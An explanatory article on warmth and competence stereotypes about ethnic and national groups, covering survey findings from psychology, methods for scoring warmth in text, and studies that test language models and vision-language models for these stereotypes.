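# Warmth stereotypes about ethnic groups in language models and vision-language models

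## What warmth means and where people place ethnic groups

In social psychology, warmth is how well-intentioned a person or group seems to others. Psychologists usually pair it with competence, which is how able the person or group seems to act on those intentions. Researchers have recently applied both measures to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. They test which ethnic, racial and national groups the models associate with friendliness and honesty, and which with coldness or bad faith. Most of these experiments take their definitions from surveys of people, and several use the survey results as a benchmark.

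The surveys are based on the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) proposed in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. They argued that most stereotypes are mixed, meaning that people credit a group with either warmth or competence and deny it the other. They were responding to an older view of prejudice as plain dislike of outsiders.

### Two dimensions and their parts

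Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, trace warmth to the question of what a stranger intends towards us, and competence to the question of whether the stranger can carry it out. They cite a 1946 experiment by Solomon Asch in which participants who read about a competent person who was also "warm" pictured someone wise. When Asch changed only that word to "cold", participants pictured someone sly.

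Competence and warmth each have two parts. Competence covers ability (intelligent, skilful) and assertiveness (confident, ambitious). Warmth covers sociability (friendly, likeable, good-natured) and morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy). A person can have either part of warmth without the other. For example, a charming man may be a cheat.

The studies' "warmth" scales mix sociability and morality in different proportions. The first survey by Fiske and colleagues used "tolerant", "warm", "good-natured" and "sincere", and only "sincere" is a moral trait. Their second survey dropped "tolerant" and added "friendly", "well-intentioned" and "trustworthy". Froehlich and Schulte (2019), in *Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany*, measured only sociability, using "warm", "likable", "good-natured" and "friendly". Ji, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotypes of Social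 Groups in Mainland China*, began with nine warmth words and used a statistical test to discard those that fitted the scale poorly, including "honest", "upright" and "warm" itself. A group that people think pleasant but untrustworthy would score well on the German scale and worse on the Chinese one.

A rater can call a group warm without feeling any warmth towards it, as Fiske and colleagues point out. Warmth is also only one kind of favourable judgement. Competence is another, so a text can praise a group as brilliant and hard-working without implying anything about its kindness.

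### Four quadrants

The stereotype content model combines high or low warmth with high or low competence and links each of the four combinations to an emotion. Cuddy and colleagues later added the behaviour that each combination is expected to provoke. The groups in the table come from the American surveys of 2002.

| Warmth | Competence | Emotion | Groups | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
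| High | High | Admiration | Christians, White people, the middle class | Help and cooperation |
| High | Low | Pity | Elderly and disabled people | Help mixed with neglect |
| Low | High | Envy | Asians, Jews, rich people | Cooperation when convenient, attack when order breaks down |
| Low | Low | Contempt | Homeless people, welfare recipients | Neglect and attack |

The emotions match the groups less closely than the table suggests. When Fiske and colleagues asked 55 students how each group made people feel, on a scale from 1 to 5, the cold but competent groups drew slightly more admiration (2.82) than envy (2.58). The groups low on both warmth and competence drew more pity (3.39) than contempt (2.50), although no other cluster drew as much contempt.

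The envy quadrant has the worst history. People will shop at a successful minority's stores in ordinary times and loot those same stores in a crisis. Cuddy and colleagues cite Koreans in Los Angeles, Chinese people in Indonesia, Tutsis in Rwanda and Jews in Europe. A stereotype that sounds half flattering can therefore do serious harm, and a test that detects only insults would miss it.

### Why a group seems warm or cold

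The model also predicts how warm and competent people will think a group is. People infer competence from status, so they assume a group's members are able if those members hold prestigious jobs and earn well. They infer coldness from competition, so they assume a group has bad intentions toward them if its gains seem to come at the expense of "people like me".

The first prediction holds up very well and the second only moderately. In the second American survey, status and competence correlated at .98 across groups, where 1 would be a perfect match, while competition and warmth correlated at -.64. Fiske (2017), in *Stereotyping Immigrants*, reports correlations of .90 and -.32 for 37 national samples. Mainland China is an exception. Ji and colleagues found correlations of nearly equal strength there, .81 for status and competence and -.77 for competition and warmth.

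The effects of status and competition seem even less separate for immigrant groups. Froehlich and Schulte preregistered a statistical model in which status affected only competence, and threat (their broader version of competition, which includes a clash of values) affected only warmth. It fitted their data badly. In the model that did fit, higher status raised warmth (a standardised effect of .31) about as much as threat lowered it (-.33), so a low warmth score for an immigrant group may partly reflect its poverty. They suggest that German debates about immigration combine worries about jobs, welfare and culture, so respondents no longer keep them apart.

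### Where respondents place ethnic groups

In surveys in this tradition, one sample of people typically names the groups that matter in their society. A second sample rates each group on the trait scales, usually from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings and look for clusters. The researchers ask respondents how society sees each group rather than for their own opinion. This wording makes it easier to answer candidly, and it means the results describe stereotypes people know, whether or not they believe them.

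In the main American survey by Fiske and colleagues, 148 students in Massachusetts rated 25 groups. Asians and Jews were in a cluster with rich people, professionals, educated people and men, which averaged 4.29 for competence and 3.23 for warmth. White people were in a cluster rated high on both, at 3.78 for competence and 3.79 for warmth. Black people, Hispanics, Muslims and Native Americans were in the middle, at 3.16 for competence and 3.14 for warmth.

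The students gave the cluster containing Asians and Jews a warmth score of 3.23, which is above the midpoint of the scale and not reliably different from the 3.14 they gave the middle cluster, which contains Black people and Hispanics. The "cold" groups count as cold because they scored lower on warmth than White, Christian and middle-class people, and because of the gap between their own two scores. That gap was 0.89 points for Asians and 0.83 for Jews, compared with 0.26 for Black people and almost nothing for Hispanics.

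The middling score for Black people seems to average two stereotypes that differ by class. In another survey, the researchers asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people. Black professionals fell in the competent but less warm cluster, with Asians and Jews. Poor Black people fell near the bottom on both warmth and competence, with poor White people and welfare recipients. Any study that prompts a model with only the word "Black" has the same problem.

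In *Stereotype content model explains prejudice for an envied outgroup*, Lin and colleagues (2005) reduced 131 statements about racial attitudes to a 25-item scale measuring two beliefs about Asian Americans: that they are excessively competent and that they lack sociability. People who scored higher on the scale had different patterns of friendship with Asian Americans and overestimated their presence on campus. In the last of six studies, the belief that Asian Americans are unsociable drove rejection of them, while the belief that they are too competent did not. The stereotype of Asian Americans as cold is therefore mainly about aloofness. This does not imply that people think Asian Americans are dishonest, and a scale that combines sociability with morality cannot show whether they do.

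People rate immigrants as a general category low on both warmth and competence. Lee and Fiske (2006), in *Not an outgroup, not yet an ingroup*, found that ratings vary once respondents know where the immigrants come from and what class they belong to. Most specific groups then received a mixed stereotype, high on one dimension and low on the other.

The most detailed figures come from Germany, where Froehlich and Schulte surveyed 200 people in early 2017, most of them students at a distance-learning university. Each respondent rated Germans and five of 17 immigrant groups. A selection:

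| Group | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants from Italy | 3.75 | 3.40 |
| Immigrants from Greece | 3.42 | 2.80 |
| Germans | 3.19 | 4.31 |
| Immigrants from African countries | 3.12 | 2.34 |
| Immigrants from China | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| Immigrants from Turkey | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Immigrants from Syria | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Immigrants from Russia | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| Immigrants from Arabic countries | 2.39 | 2.62 |

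Chinese immigrants again have a wide gap between competence and warmth, yet they rank sixth of the 18 groups on warmth, ahead of every group from the Middle East and North Africa. Respondents also saw Italians and Greeks as warmer than Germans, the home group. Warmth varied less than competence, with 1.36 points between the highest and lowest groups, against 2.11 for competence. The clusters in the American survey also differed less in warmth than in competence, so researchers testing a model for warmth stereotypes are looking for the smaller of the two differences.

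Canadian students gave broadly similar ratings. In *English Canadian Stereotypes of Ethnic Groups*, Kil (2014) asked 167 of them about 16 groups. They rated British, German, Italian and Ukrainian people high on both warmth and competence. Immigrants from China and Korea scored high on competence but lower on warmth, while the reverse was true of Filipino, East Indian and Jamaican immigrants. *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* gives a common summary of Western opinion, in which East Asians are rated low on warmth alone and people from the Global South low on both dimensions. The Canadian ratings of Jamaican, Filipino and East Indian immigrants contradict the claim about the Global South, as does the German warmth score for African immigrants. The summary may serve as a first guess about a region, but it is a poor standard for judging a model's stereotype of a particular group.

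### How placements shift

Different raters can place the same group in quite different positions. American and German respondents see Chinese people as highly competent. But in a Hong Kong survey of 60 students, summarised by Ji and colleagues, "mainlanders" fell into the cluster rated low on both warmth and competence, along with Pakistanis, Filipino maids and the unemployed. The students placed "Chinese" in the middle on both dimensions, so they distinguished between two labels that an outsider might treat as one.

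Studies in mainland China contain little data on ethnicity, so they are a weak basis for comparison with Chinese language models. Ji and colleagues collected ratings from 1,315 students in 2018, far more than any earlier student survey in their review, but none of the 41 groups the students rated was ethnic. The wording of the opening question used to draw up the list probably contributed. It listed age, gender, income, occupation, residence and class as ways to think of groups, whereas the American version named ethnicity and race first. In one earlier mainland study in their review, national minorities scored in the middle on both warmth and competence. In another, northerners scored high on both, while southerners scored high on competence but low on warmth.

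An earlier survey in western Germany found that respondents saw "Asians" as both warm and competent, which matches neither the American results nor the later German score for immigrants from China. The two German surveys used different labels, samples and lists of groups. *Racism in Europe* reports that German stereotypes of Black people do not exactly match American ones either. The approach can still be used in other countries, although groups' positions on the map vary from place to place. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* (Grigoryev, Fiske and Batkhina, 2019) sorted 60 ethnic groups into four clusters using ratings from 438 Russians.

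Stereotypes also change within one country. Cuddy and colleagues note that Americans in the mid-19th century saw the Chinese labourers who built the railways as neither especially competent nor especially trustworthy. The stereotype of the cold but gifted technician came later, with migrants who did different jobs, as the theory would predict.

Agreement is higher within a single society at one time. Fiske and colleagues compared the answers of White women, White men and members of minorities in three of their samples and found differences in only 8% of 280 tests. But the minority samples were small, and participants were reporting society's view, so they could agree on the stereotype and still disagree about the group themselves.

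### Are two dimensions enough?

The sharpest criticism of the model's method is that if a questionnaire contains only warmth and competence words, the answers can vary only on warmth and competence. Alex Koch and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, tried to avoid this by asking participants to judge how similar various groups were, without giving them any traits. Participants did this, for instance, by arranging the groups' names on a screen so that similar groups were close together. The researchers then worked out which dimensions best explained the distances.

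Across seven studies with 4,451 participants, Koch and colleagues found that people distinguish groups along two dimensions. The first is agency, meaning power and socio-economic success, which resembles competence and status combined. The second is beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Communion, their word for warmth, did not appear as a separate dimension. Instead, people saw groups near the middle of the two dimensions as warmer than groups at the extremes. On this account, people do perceive warmth, but it derives from a group's position on agency and beliefs. A study that measures warmth without measuring beliefs therefore leaves out something people use spontaneously.

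Older data in which respondents did choose among many traits offer some support for two dimensions. Cuddy and colleagues went back to a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Princeton students picked adjectives for ten ethnic groups from a list of 100. Judges classed 60% of the adjectives the students picked as warmth or competence traits. The breakdown supports the theory less well, at least for ethnic groups, since 33 were competence traits, 17 were warmth traits and 34 were neither. Cuddy and colleagues attributed the rest to unusual words on the list, such as "nationalistic". But that word describes a political outlook, which is close to what Koch's second dimension covers.

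The two camps gave a better reply in a joint paper. *Groups' Warmth Is a Personal Matter* (Koch, Fiske and others, 2020) found that people agree less about a group's warmth than about its status or politics. A conservative and a progressive will both recognise an activist group as progressive, but they will differ over whether its members are nice. Averaging over many raters cancels much of the warmth signal and leaves the dimensions people agree on. Warmth can therefore matter a great deal to each person's judgement and still show up only weakly in ratings averaged across society.

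In the 2021 paper *Navigating the Social World*, Andrea Abele, Naomi Ellemers, Fiske, Koch and Vincent Yzerbyt settled on two basic dimensions, getting ahead and getting along, with beliefs as a third that matters in some contexts. They also kept friendliness and morality as separate parts of getting along. Ellemers had argued for that split since 2007, when she, Colin Leach and Manuela Barreto found that morality mattered more than sociability or competence in how people evaluate their own groups. The compromise supports measuring warmth if researchers say which part they measured. It does not show that two scores capture a whole stereotype, and researchers who let chatbots describe groups freely have since sorted the answers into fourteen dimensions.

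### How a model could pick up these judgements

A language model is a neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To predict well, it has to capture regularities in how people write, including which adjectives tend to follow the name of a nationality and which characters in fiction turn out to be crooks. It picks up stereotypes from many sentences that fit them, though few state them outright. Developers then train chatbots further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, which can change how a model answers a direct question without removing the associations it learned from the text.

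Vision-language models learn from pictures as well as text. One type, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, learns to match images with captions. It turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that a photograph and a fitting caption have similar embeddings. A second type takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Both types can learn links between faces and words from photo captions, for example if some faces appear more often in smiling family scenes and others in crime reports.

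A model's warmth stereotypes may not simply match those found in a survey. Its training text spans many countries and more than a century, so it may include both the railway labourer and the software engineer, and some languages supply far more of the text than others. People also judge a group as cold partly because they feel it competes with them. A model has no job or neighbourhood to lose, so its stereotypes can only reflect the judgements of people who wrote about such competition.

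## How a text gets a warmth score

Most experiments on language models produce text, such as a list of adjectives, a story or a description of a photograph. To compare groups, researchers have to turn that text into a number. They mainly do this in four ways: they ask a model for a score, count words from a warmth dictionary, measure how close the text's embedding is to those of warmth words, or train a classifier on sentences that people have labelled. These methods can give the same sentence different scores, so a result about a group's warmth depends partly on which one the researchers used.

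### Asking for a number

A researcher can ask a model to rate a group's warmth from 1 to 5, as a survey asks people to. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) compares such ratings with people's using the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from -1 to 1. Agreement was strong for competence but only moderate for warmth, and the models rated groups more positively overall than people did. The order in which a model ranks the groups is therefore more informative than the difference between, for example, its rating of 3.8 and a survey's 3.2.

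A model can also rate text that someone else wrote. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) gave models a social media post, named the person or group it was about, and asked how trustworthy or sociable the post made that target seem. Their prompts defined the trait, warned about sarcasm and told the model to read the post as an average person would.

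When a model scores a text for warmth, its own stereotypes can affect the score. If a sentence describes a quiet Syrian neighbour, the score may reflect the word "Syrian" as well as the word "quiet". Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding the group's name before scoring, though other clues to ethnicity may remain.

### Counting words

Word counting needs a list of words that stand for warmth. In *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) started with 341 words that psychologists had already used to measure traits and beliefs. When they asked 201 Americans to describe 20 social groups, the 341 words covered only 20% of the answers. The list had "thief", for instance, but not "robber". They expanded it with WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and antonyms, and ended with 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries.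 These covered 84% of the answers in a new sample.

That figure includes dictionaries for topics such as health, work and clothing. Only two of the 28 dictionaries, sociability and morality, measure warmth. In the data from *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, the four dictionaries for warmth and competence together matched 45% of the distinct words.

The dictionaries give two scores. Prevalence is the share of words that concern warmth. Direction is the average over those words, counting 1 for a warm word and -1 for a cold one. Suppose someone describes a group in seven words, of which "friendly" and "honest" are warm, "sly" is cold and the other four concern money and clothes. Prevalence is then 3/7, or 0.43, and direction is (1 + 1 - 1)/3, or 0.33. The two scores can rank groups differently. On rating scales, people place both doctors and nurses high on warmth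 and competence. When they choose their own words, they say more about warmth for nurses and more about competence for doctors.

To check the direction score, Nicolas and colleagues had 251 people describe groups in their own words and then rate the same groups on ordinary scales. The score correlated with rated warmth at .36 and explained about 14% of the variation in the ratings, so the two are only loosely related. Morality words predicted the ratings somewhat better than sociability words (.42 versus .34).

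Counting works best on single trait words and is less reliable on running text. It scores "not friendly" as friendly, misses sarcasm, and does not distinguish between the senses of a word. Nicolas and colleagues chose the senses of their seed words by hand before expanding the list, because a word like "warm" can also refer to temperature. But the finished morality dictionary still contains "setup", in the sense of framing an innocent person, so a plain count would treat a sentence about a computer setup as a remark about bad character. Sociability and morality together have 2,295 entries on the cold side and 982 on the warm side, so there are more ways for an accidental match to lower a score than to raise it.

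### Projecting an embedding

A word's embedding can be read as a set of coordinates, and words with similar meanings lie close together. In *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) used this to score words that no dictionary lists. They averaged the embeddings of the warm seed words from the Nicolas dictionary and subtracted the average for the cold seed words, which gave a warmth direction pointing from cold to warm. A new word's warmth score is its position along this direction. They built a competence direction in the same way.

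The researchers tested the method on 3,159 words from the expanded dictionary that they had not used to build the arrows. The method put 85% of the warmth words on the correct side of zero with the best set of embeddings, and 73% with the worst, which came from tweets.

Placing whole groups was harder. Fraser and colleagues averaged the embeddings of stereotype words that crowd-workers had written about each group. Of the 24 groups with a known place in the survey literature, 67% landed in the expected quadrant. The method placed Arabs among the groups seen as cold but competent, rather than cold and incompetent as in the surveys, probably because words such as "dangerous" and "violent" imply an ability to act.

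A more basic problem, seen in the appendix's word lists, is that a projection gives every text a warmth score, whether or not the text concerns warmth. The words averaged for Ethiopians were mostly "skinny", "starving" and "hungry". None of these describes anyone's intentions, but their average still has a position on the warmth arrow. A filter for unusual words can make this worse. For Russians, it kept "drunk", "alcoholic" and "vodka" and removed "deceitful", "mean" and "scammer", which are plainly about warmth.

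In a second paper, *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, the same team (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2022) moved from words to sentences. They put each seed word into a template such as "These people are always friendly" and used embeddings of the whole sentence. They then replaced "always" with "never" to test whether the score would flip. With a method that averages the embeddings of the individual words, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 9.8%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the method classified every "never" sentence the same way as its "always" version. The best sentence model scored above 95% on both versions.

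On crowd-workers' sentences about 22 groups, the projection put 82% of the groups in the expected quadrant, while word counting put 45% there. About 60% of the sentences contained no warmth word from the dictionary, so counting could not score their warmth. Counting could also give the wrong score when it did find a word. It scored "looks like an evil scientist" as warm because "like" appears in the sociability list.

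The 82% is weaker evidence for ethnic stereotypes than it seems, because only four of the 22 labels are ethnic or national (Japanese, African, Hispanic and Arab). Most of the others are occupations or family roles. The expected answers are also rough. For example, the test counts "cold and incompetent" as correct for Hispanics, but the American students of 2002 placed them in the middle on both dimensions.

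### When warmth and competence overlap

In practice, the warmth and competence directions overlap rather than being perpendicular, since "kind" and "clever" are both praise and both describe people. A text's closeness to one direction is therefore related to its closeness to the other, which complicates the projection. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for projecting onto overlapping directions and uses it to score models' descriptions of people in images.

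The formula uses three dot products. A dot product multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. For embeddings of length 1, it ranges from -1 if they point in opposite directions to 1 if they are identical. In the formula, d is the dot product of the warmth and competence directions, dw is the text's dot product with the warmth direction, and dc is its dot product with the competence direction.

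Now suppose that the text's embedding consists of some amount of the warmth direction, some amount of the competence direction, and a remainder perpendicular to both. The remainder contributes nothing to dw or dc. But because the directions overlap, each amount contributes to both:

dw = warmth + d × competence

dc = d × warmth + competence

The second equation gives competence = dc - d × warmth. Putting that into the first gives dw = warmth + d × dc - d² × warmth, and so

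warmth = (dw - d × dc) / (1 - d²)

If d is zero, the warmth score is dw. Otherwise, the formula subtracts the part of the text's closeness to warmth words that its closeness to competence words could explain. The competence formula is the same, with dw and dc swapped.

Here are two invented texts, with d = 0.6. They are equally close to the warmth words, and the second is closer to the competence words.

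| | dw | dc | Warmth score | Competence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.406 |
| Second text | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.063 | 0.563 |

The second text's warmth score is less than half the first's, although both texts are equally close to the warmth words. If dc rose above 0.67, the warmth score would turn negative.

The formula itself can therefore produce part of an observed trade-off between warmth and competence. If dw and dc vary equally and are uncorrelated across a large set of texts, then with d = 0.6 the warmth and competence scores will correlate at -.88. The geometry is correct, but whether the scores are psychologically valid depends on whether the overlap between the directions should be removed. If that overlap is partly general praise, a text that praises a group's intelligence without mentioning its character will lose warmth points. A group that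 models describe as brilliant may then look cold, which is what the stereotype content model predicts for Asians and Jews. Researchers can check for this effect by reporting dw and dc alongside the final scores.

The overlap may also be large. Nicolas and colleagues found a similarity of .896 between the average embeddings of their warmth and competence dictionaries. If d were that high, every rise of 0.01 in dc would lower the warmth score by about 0.045, and small, incidental differences in wording would dominate the result. If d were negative, closeness to competence words would instead raise the warmth score.

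Fraser and colleagues found a negative relation between their warmth and competence sentences, so they changed the training sentences. The seed dictionary labels each word on only one dimension, so "These people are always friendly" has a warmth label but no competence label. They wrote new sentences with two traits each, such as "smart and friendly" for one corner of the map and "stupid and cruel" for the opposite corner, then rotated the map by 45 degrees to line it up with the usual axes. This raised accuracy on two-trait test sentences from 77.7% to 84.4%.

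### Topic and temperature

Choi and colleagues built their warmth direction from positive words, such as "friendly", "trustworthy" and "sincere", without subtracting any cold ones. This risks giving cold texts high warmth scores, because opposites tend to have similar embeddings. People use "friendly" and "hostile" in much the same kinds of sentence, so the two words' embeddings share a large component that means roughly "about how someone treats others".

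In a simplified example, the embedding of "friendly" is 0.8 of this shared topic plus 0.6 of pleasant tone, and the embedding of "hostile" is 0.8 of the topic minus 0.6 of the tone. A direction built from "friendly" alone gives "hostile" a score of 0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28. A sentence about the weather, which has neither component, scores 0, so "hostile" is rated warmer than the weather. Subtracting "hostile" from "friendly" cancels the topic and leaves only the tone, and "hostile" then scores -0.6. A direction built only from positive words therefore mixes topic with tone, or, in the Nicolas dictionary's terms, prevalence with direction.

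Choi and colleagues report that their warmth scores correlate at only .189 with a standard measure of sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). They take this as a sign that warmth captures something sentiment misses, but the scores could equally reflect the text's topic. When Ayesh and colleagues had people label social media posts, sentiment correlated at .72 with trust and .73 with sociability. Those were political posts, which are full of anger, while Choi and colleagues scored image descriptions, which are mostly bland, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right. Still, a valid warmth score should usually be lower for nastier texts.

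A warmth score can also reflect physical temperature. Choi and colleagues list "hot", "heated", "delicious" and "fluffy" among the words close to their warmth direction. A picture of a cook beside a steaming pan could therefore get a higher warmth score because of the food. If one ethnic group appears more often with food, or a model mentions food more often when describing that group, the error will look like a stereotype. Placing the seed words in sentences about people probably reduces this error, because "These people are always warm" has only one likely meaning.

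### Checking scores against human readers

All these methods need a standard to check them against, and until recently there was no large collection of sentences that people had labelled for warmth. Ayesh and colleagues made one with 1,633 sentence-target pairs. Between four and seven people rated each pair from -3 to +3, with separate ratings for trust (which corresponds to the moral part of warmth), sociability and competence.

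The raters agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was .60 for trust, .50 for sociability and .30 for competence. Averages were steadier than individual ratings. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the halves' average scores correlated at .76 for trust and .68 for sociability. So human readers find warmth easier to judge than competence in these posts, although the models in the rating study above matched people better on competence.

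The researchers then tested six language models and BERTweet, a smaller model built for tweets, which they trained further on part of the data. The table gives the best result for each trait. "Within one point" means the model's answer was at most one step from the human label.

| Trait | Seven-point accuracy | Within one point | Accuracy for low, neutral or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
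| Sociability | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

No model matched the exact human label even half the time. The raters disagreed with each other so much that exact matches were hard to achieve, and most errors by the best models were small. Scores were much higher on the three-way labels, but most posts in the collection are negative, so a program that always answered "low" would be right for about 58% of the pairs on trust and 62% on sociability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, did best on three-way sociability but did worse than the older GPT-4o on trust. Showing the models worked examples often made them less accurate, partly because they then labeled sarcastic posts as neutral.

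An accuracy of 83% can be good enough for comparing groups across thousands of texts, because random errors tend to cancel out. But if a classifier makes systematic errors, such as misreading one group's slang or treating criticism of discrimination as hostility, more data will only make the wrong answer look more certain. The collection can't be used to detect such errors for ethnic groups, because none of its seven targets is an ethnic group. The targets are Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Barack Obama, women, religious people, atheists and climate activists.

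The human ratings offer one useful comparison for the projection formula. Competence correlated positively with both trust (.67) and sociability (.68), so if a scoring method found a strong trade-off between warmth and competence in these posts, its results would contradict the ratings. People who attack a politician's honesty usually attack his ability as well, though there are exceptions: one post compared Trump to Hitler, and the raters scored it -3 for trust and +2 for competence.

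### Translating the word lists

Nearly all the word lists began in English. In *Korean Stereotype Content Model*, Kim and Johnson (2025) made a Korean version from 285 of the Nicolas seed words, 157 for warmth and 128 for competence. They translated the words with Papago, a Korean translation program, and had an expert translator check the results. They then put the words into simple sentences, translated those into English and back to get paraphrases, and ended with 3,420 labelled sentences.

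A multilingual model trained on these sentences predicted the warmth label correctly 92% of the time. A Korean version of Meta's Llama model, which saw only four examples in its prompt, was correct between 50% and 54% of the time. The 92% accuracy shows that a model can learn the list, but not that Korean speakers would agree with it, because every label came from the English original.

Kim and Johnson had the translator check whether each translation was grammatically correct and whether each Korean word appeared only once. These checks do not show whether the Korean word is as warm as the English one, or whether it is more about manners or morals. Because repeats were not allowed, some translations may not use the most natural word. *EVOKE* (2026), a study of English and Korean emotion words, notes that meanings in the two languages seldom match one to one. For example, English "dismay"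 has no exact Korean equivalent.

Kim and Johnson also tested their model on real Korean comments about 19 social groups and compared the results with an earlier survey in South Korea. Many groups were rated similarly in both, including women as warm but less competent and the unemployed as low in both warmth and competence. Civil servants scored high on both dimensions in the model's results but low on both in the survey, though the model had only nine comments about them. The analysis covered age, gender, religion and occupation, so it offers no direct support for using the list on ethnic groups. The researchers could check the theory's link between status and competence against wage data, but they had no measure of competition to test its prediction about warmth.

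Instead of translating their dictionaries word by word, Nicolas and colleagues produced a trial Spanish version by translating particular senses, so that "warm" as a trait and "warm" as a temperature can become different words. In *Comparing social perceptions of culturally emic protagonists*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues write separate warmth and competence questions for each language. These questions suit local usage better, but they make scores harder to compare across languages, since a difference between two countries may come from the questions. When a study instead uses one translated list to score a model's answers in several languages, a group may look colder in one language only because the words there carry less warmth.

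## Asking models directly how groups and nations are seen

The simplest way to look for warmth stereotypes in a model is to give it the questionnaire that psychologists give to people. In *StereoMap*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) gave it to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, and to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. All three models are now several generations old, but researchers still use direct ratings. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), for example, six newer models rated people from 34 Chinese regions.

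### The questionnaire

One version of the prompt closely follows the American survey of 2002. The researchers asked the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how tolerant, warm or trustworthy society thinks members of a group are. They told it to leave out its personal beliefs and report "how you think they are viewed by others". Seven traits measure warmth and eight measure competence. The researchers ran the questions ten times and averaged the answers.

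An extended version asks for five keywords about the group, then for reasons, and then for ratings. Its warmth scale has two traits for sociability ("friendly" and "sociable") and two for morality ("trustworthy" and "honest"), but Jeoung and colleagues combined all four traits into one score. This version covers nearly 100 groups and adds questions about status, emotions and behaviour. Arabs, Germans, Indians and Mexicans are included, but the published table of scores omits these groups.

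The researchers then sorted the groups with k-means clustering, which divides them into a set number of clusters (here five) so that each group lies near its cluster's average. They published averages only for the clusters, not for single groups. The table shows the average warmth of each ethnic or religious group's cluster in the first version, with average competence in brackets.

| Group | American students, 2002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
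|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asians and Jews | 3.23 (4.29) | 3.92 (4.00) | 3.08 (3.86) | 2.36 (3.97) |
| White people | 3.79 (3.78) | 3.33 (4.09) | 3.08 (3.86) | no score |
| Hispanics | 3.14 (3.16) | 3.66 (3.35) | 2.88 (3.02) | 3.91 (2.45) |
| Muslims | 3.14 (3.16) | 3.33 (3.02) | 2.88 (3.02) | 3.74 (3.94) |
| Black people | 3.14 (3.16) | 3.33 (3.02) | 2.68 (2.22) | 4.18 (3.49) |
| Native Americans | 3.14 (3.16) | 3.33 (3.02) | 2.68 (2.22) | 3.91 (2.45) |

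All three models put Asians and Jews in the same cluster and rated them as highly competent, as the students did. But the models' warmth ratings differed. Asians and Jews were in the warmest cluster for text-davinci-003 and the coldest for Bard. Black people were in Bard's warmest cluster, with elderly people, disabled people and gay men, but in GPT-3.5's coldest, with homeless people and welfare recipients. The rankings differed even between the two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5.

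Jeoung and colleagues compared the make-up of the clusters with the 2002 results but did not report a correlation with human ratings. Assigning each group its cluster's published average gives a rough estimate. Across the 24 groups in the comparison (22 for Bard), warmth correlates with the students' ratings at about .64 for text-davinci-003, .43 for Bard and .38 for GPT-3.5. For competence, the figures are .76, .74 and .82. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* also found a closer match for competence than for warmth. The models' training data may have included text about the 2002 survey, which would inflate these correlations.

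Several groups' positions changed in the extended version. Jews joined nurses and doctors in all three models, in clusters with average warmth between 3.45 and 4.26. For text-davinci-003, the warmth score for Black people fell from 3.33 to 2.53, and they shared a cluster with immigrants and welfare recipients. For GPT-3.5, they shared a cluster with CEOs, lawyers and rich people, which gave them a warmth score of 2.60 and raised their competence score from 2.22 to 3.64. The cause of these shifts is hard to identify because the extended version used different traits, asked for keywords first and added dozens of groups. A group's published score can also change just because the other groups in its cluster do.

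Jeoung and colleagues tested small changes to the prompt by removing parts of it, and the scores varied by only about 9% on average, but that test did not compare the two versions of the questionnaire. One published average also looks like a copying error. The text-davinci-003 cluster containing criminals, drug addicts and poor Black people has a warmth of 3.33, although the paper describes it as low on both dimensions. The same pair of scores, 3.33 and 3.02, appears in the results of the first version for a different set of groups.

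### Emotions, reasons and refusals

The study also reports emotions and behaviours by cluster, so its results reveal little about particular ethnic groups. The models attributed the most admiration to the cluster containing Jews, doctors and nurses. Text-davinci-003 attributed the most pity and contempt to the cluster that included poor Black people. GPT-3.5 gave its highest ratings for "fight" and "attack" to the cluster of CEOs, lawyers, rich people and Black people, but the cluster average doesn't show whether any of that hostility concerned Black people. Across all the groups, higher warmth went with more help and protection, with correlations between .63 and .66, compared with .73 in an earlier American survey.

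The researchers analysed only the models' reasons for their ratings of economic success. Reasons for the lowest ratings included poverty, stigma and discrimination. Bard often cited the US Census Bureau or the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The models gave their reasons after the ratings, so the reasons may be justifications rather than the source of the scores. Three human judges found that the reasons usually fitted the ratings, but this does not show that the reasons were true. Some ratings were extreme. For example, text-davinci-003 gave Black people the lowest possible score for wealth in every run.

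Bard refused nearly every question about poor Black people, while text-davinci-003 refused at most 5% of the questions about any group. Jeoung and colleagues reported refusals separately from the ratings and chose their final wording partly because it produced the fewest refusals. In the extended results, Bard has no score for Asians, Black people, Black professionals or poor Black people, probably because it refused so often. The missing scores are therefore mainly for ethnic groups, and Bard might have rated these groups differently from the ones it did rate.

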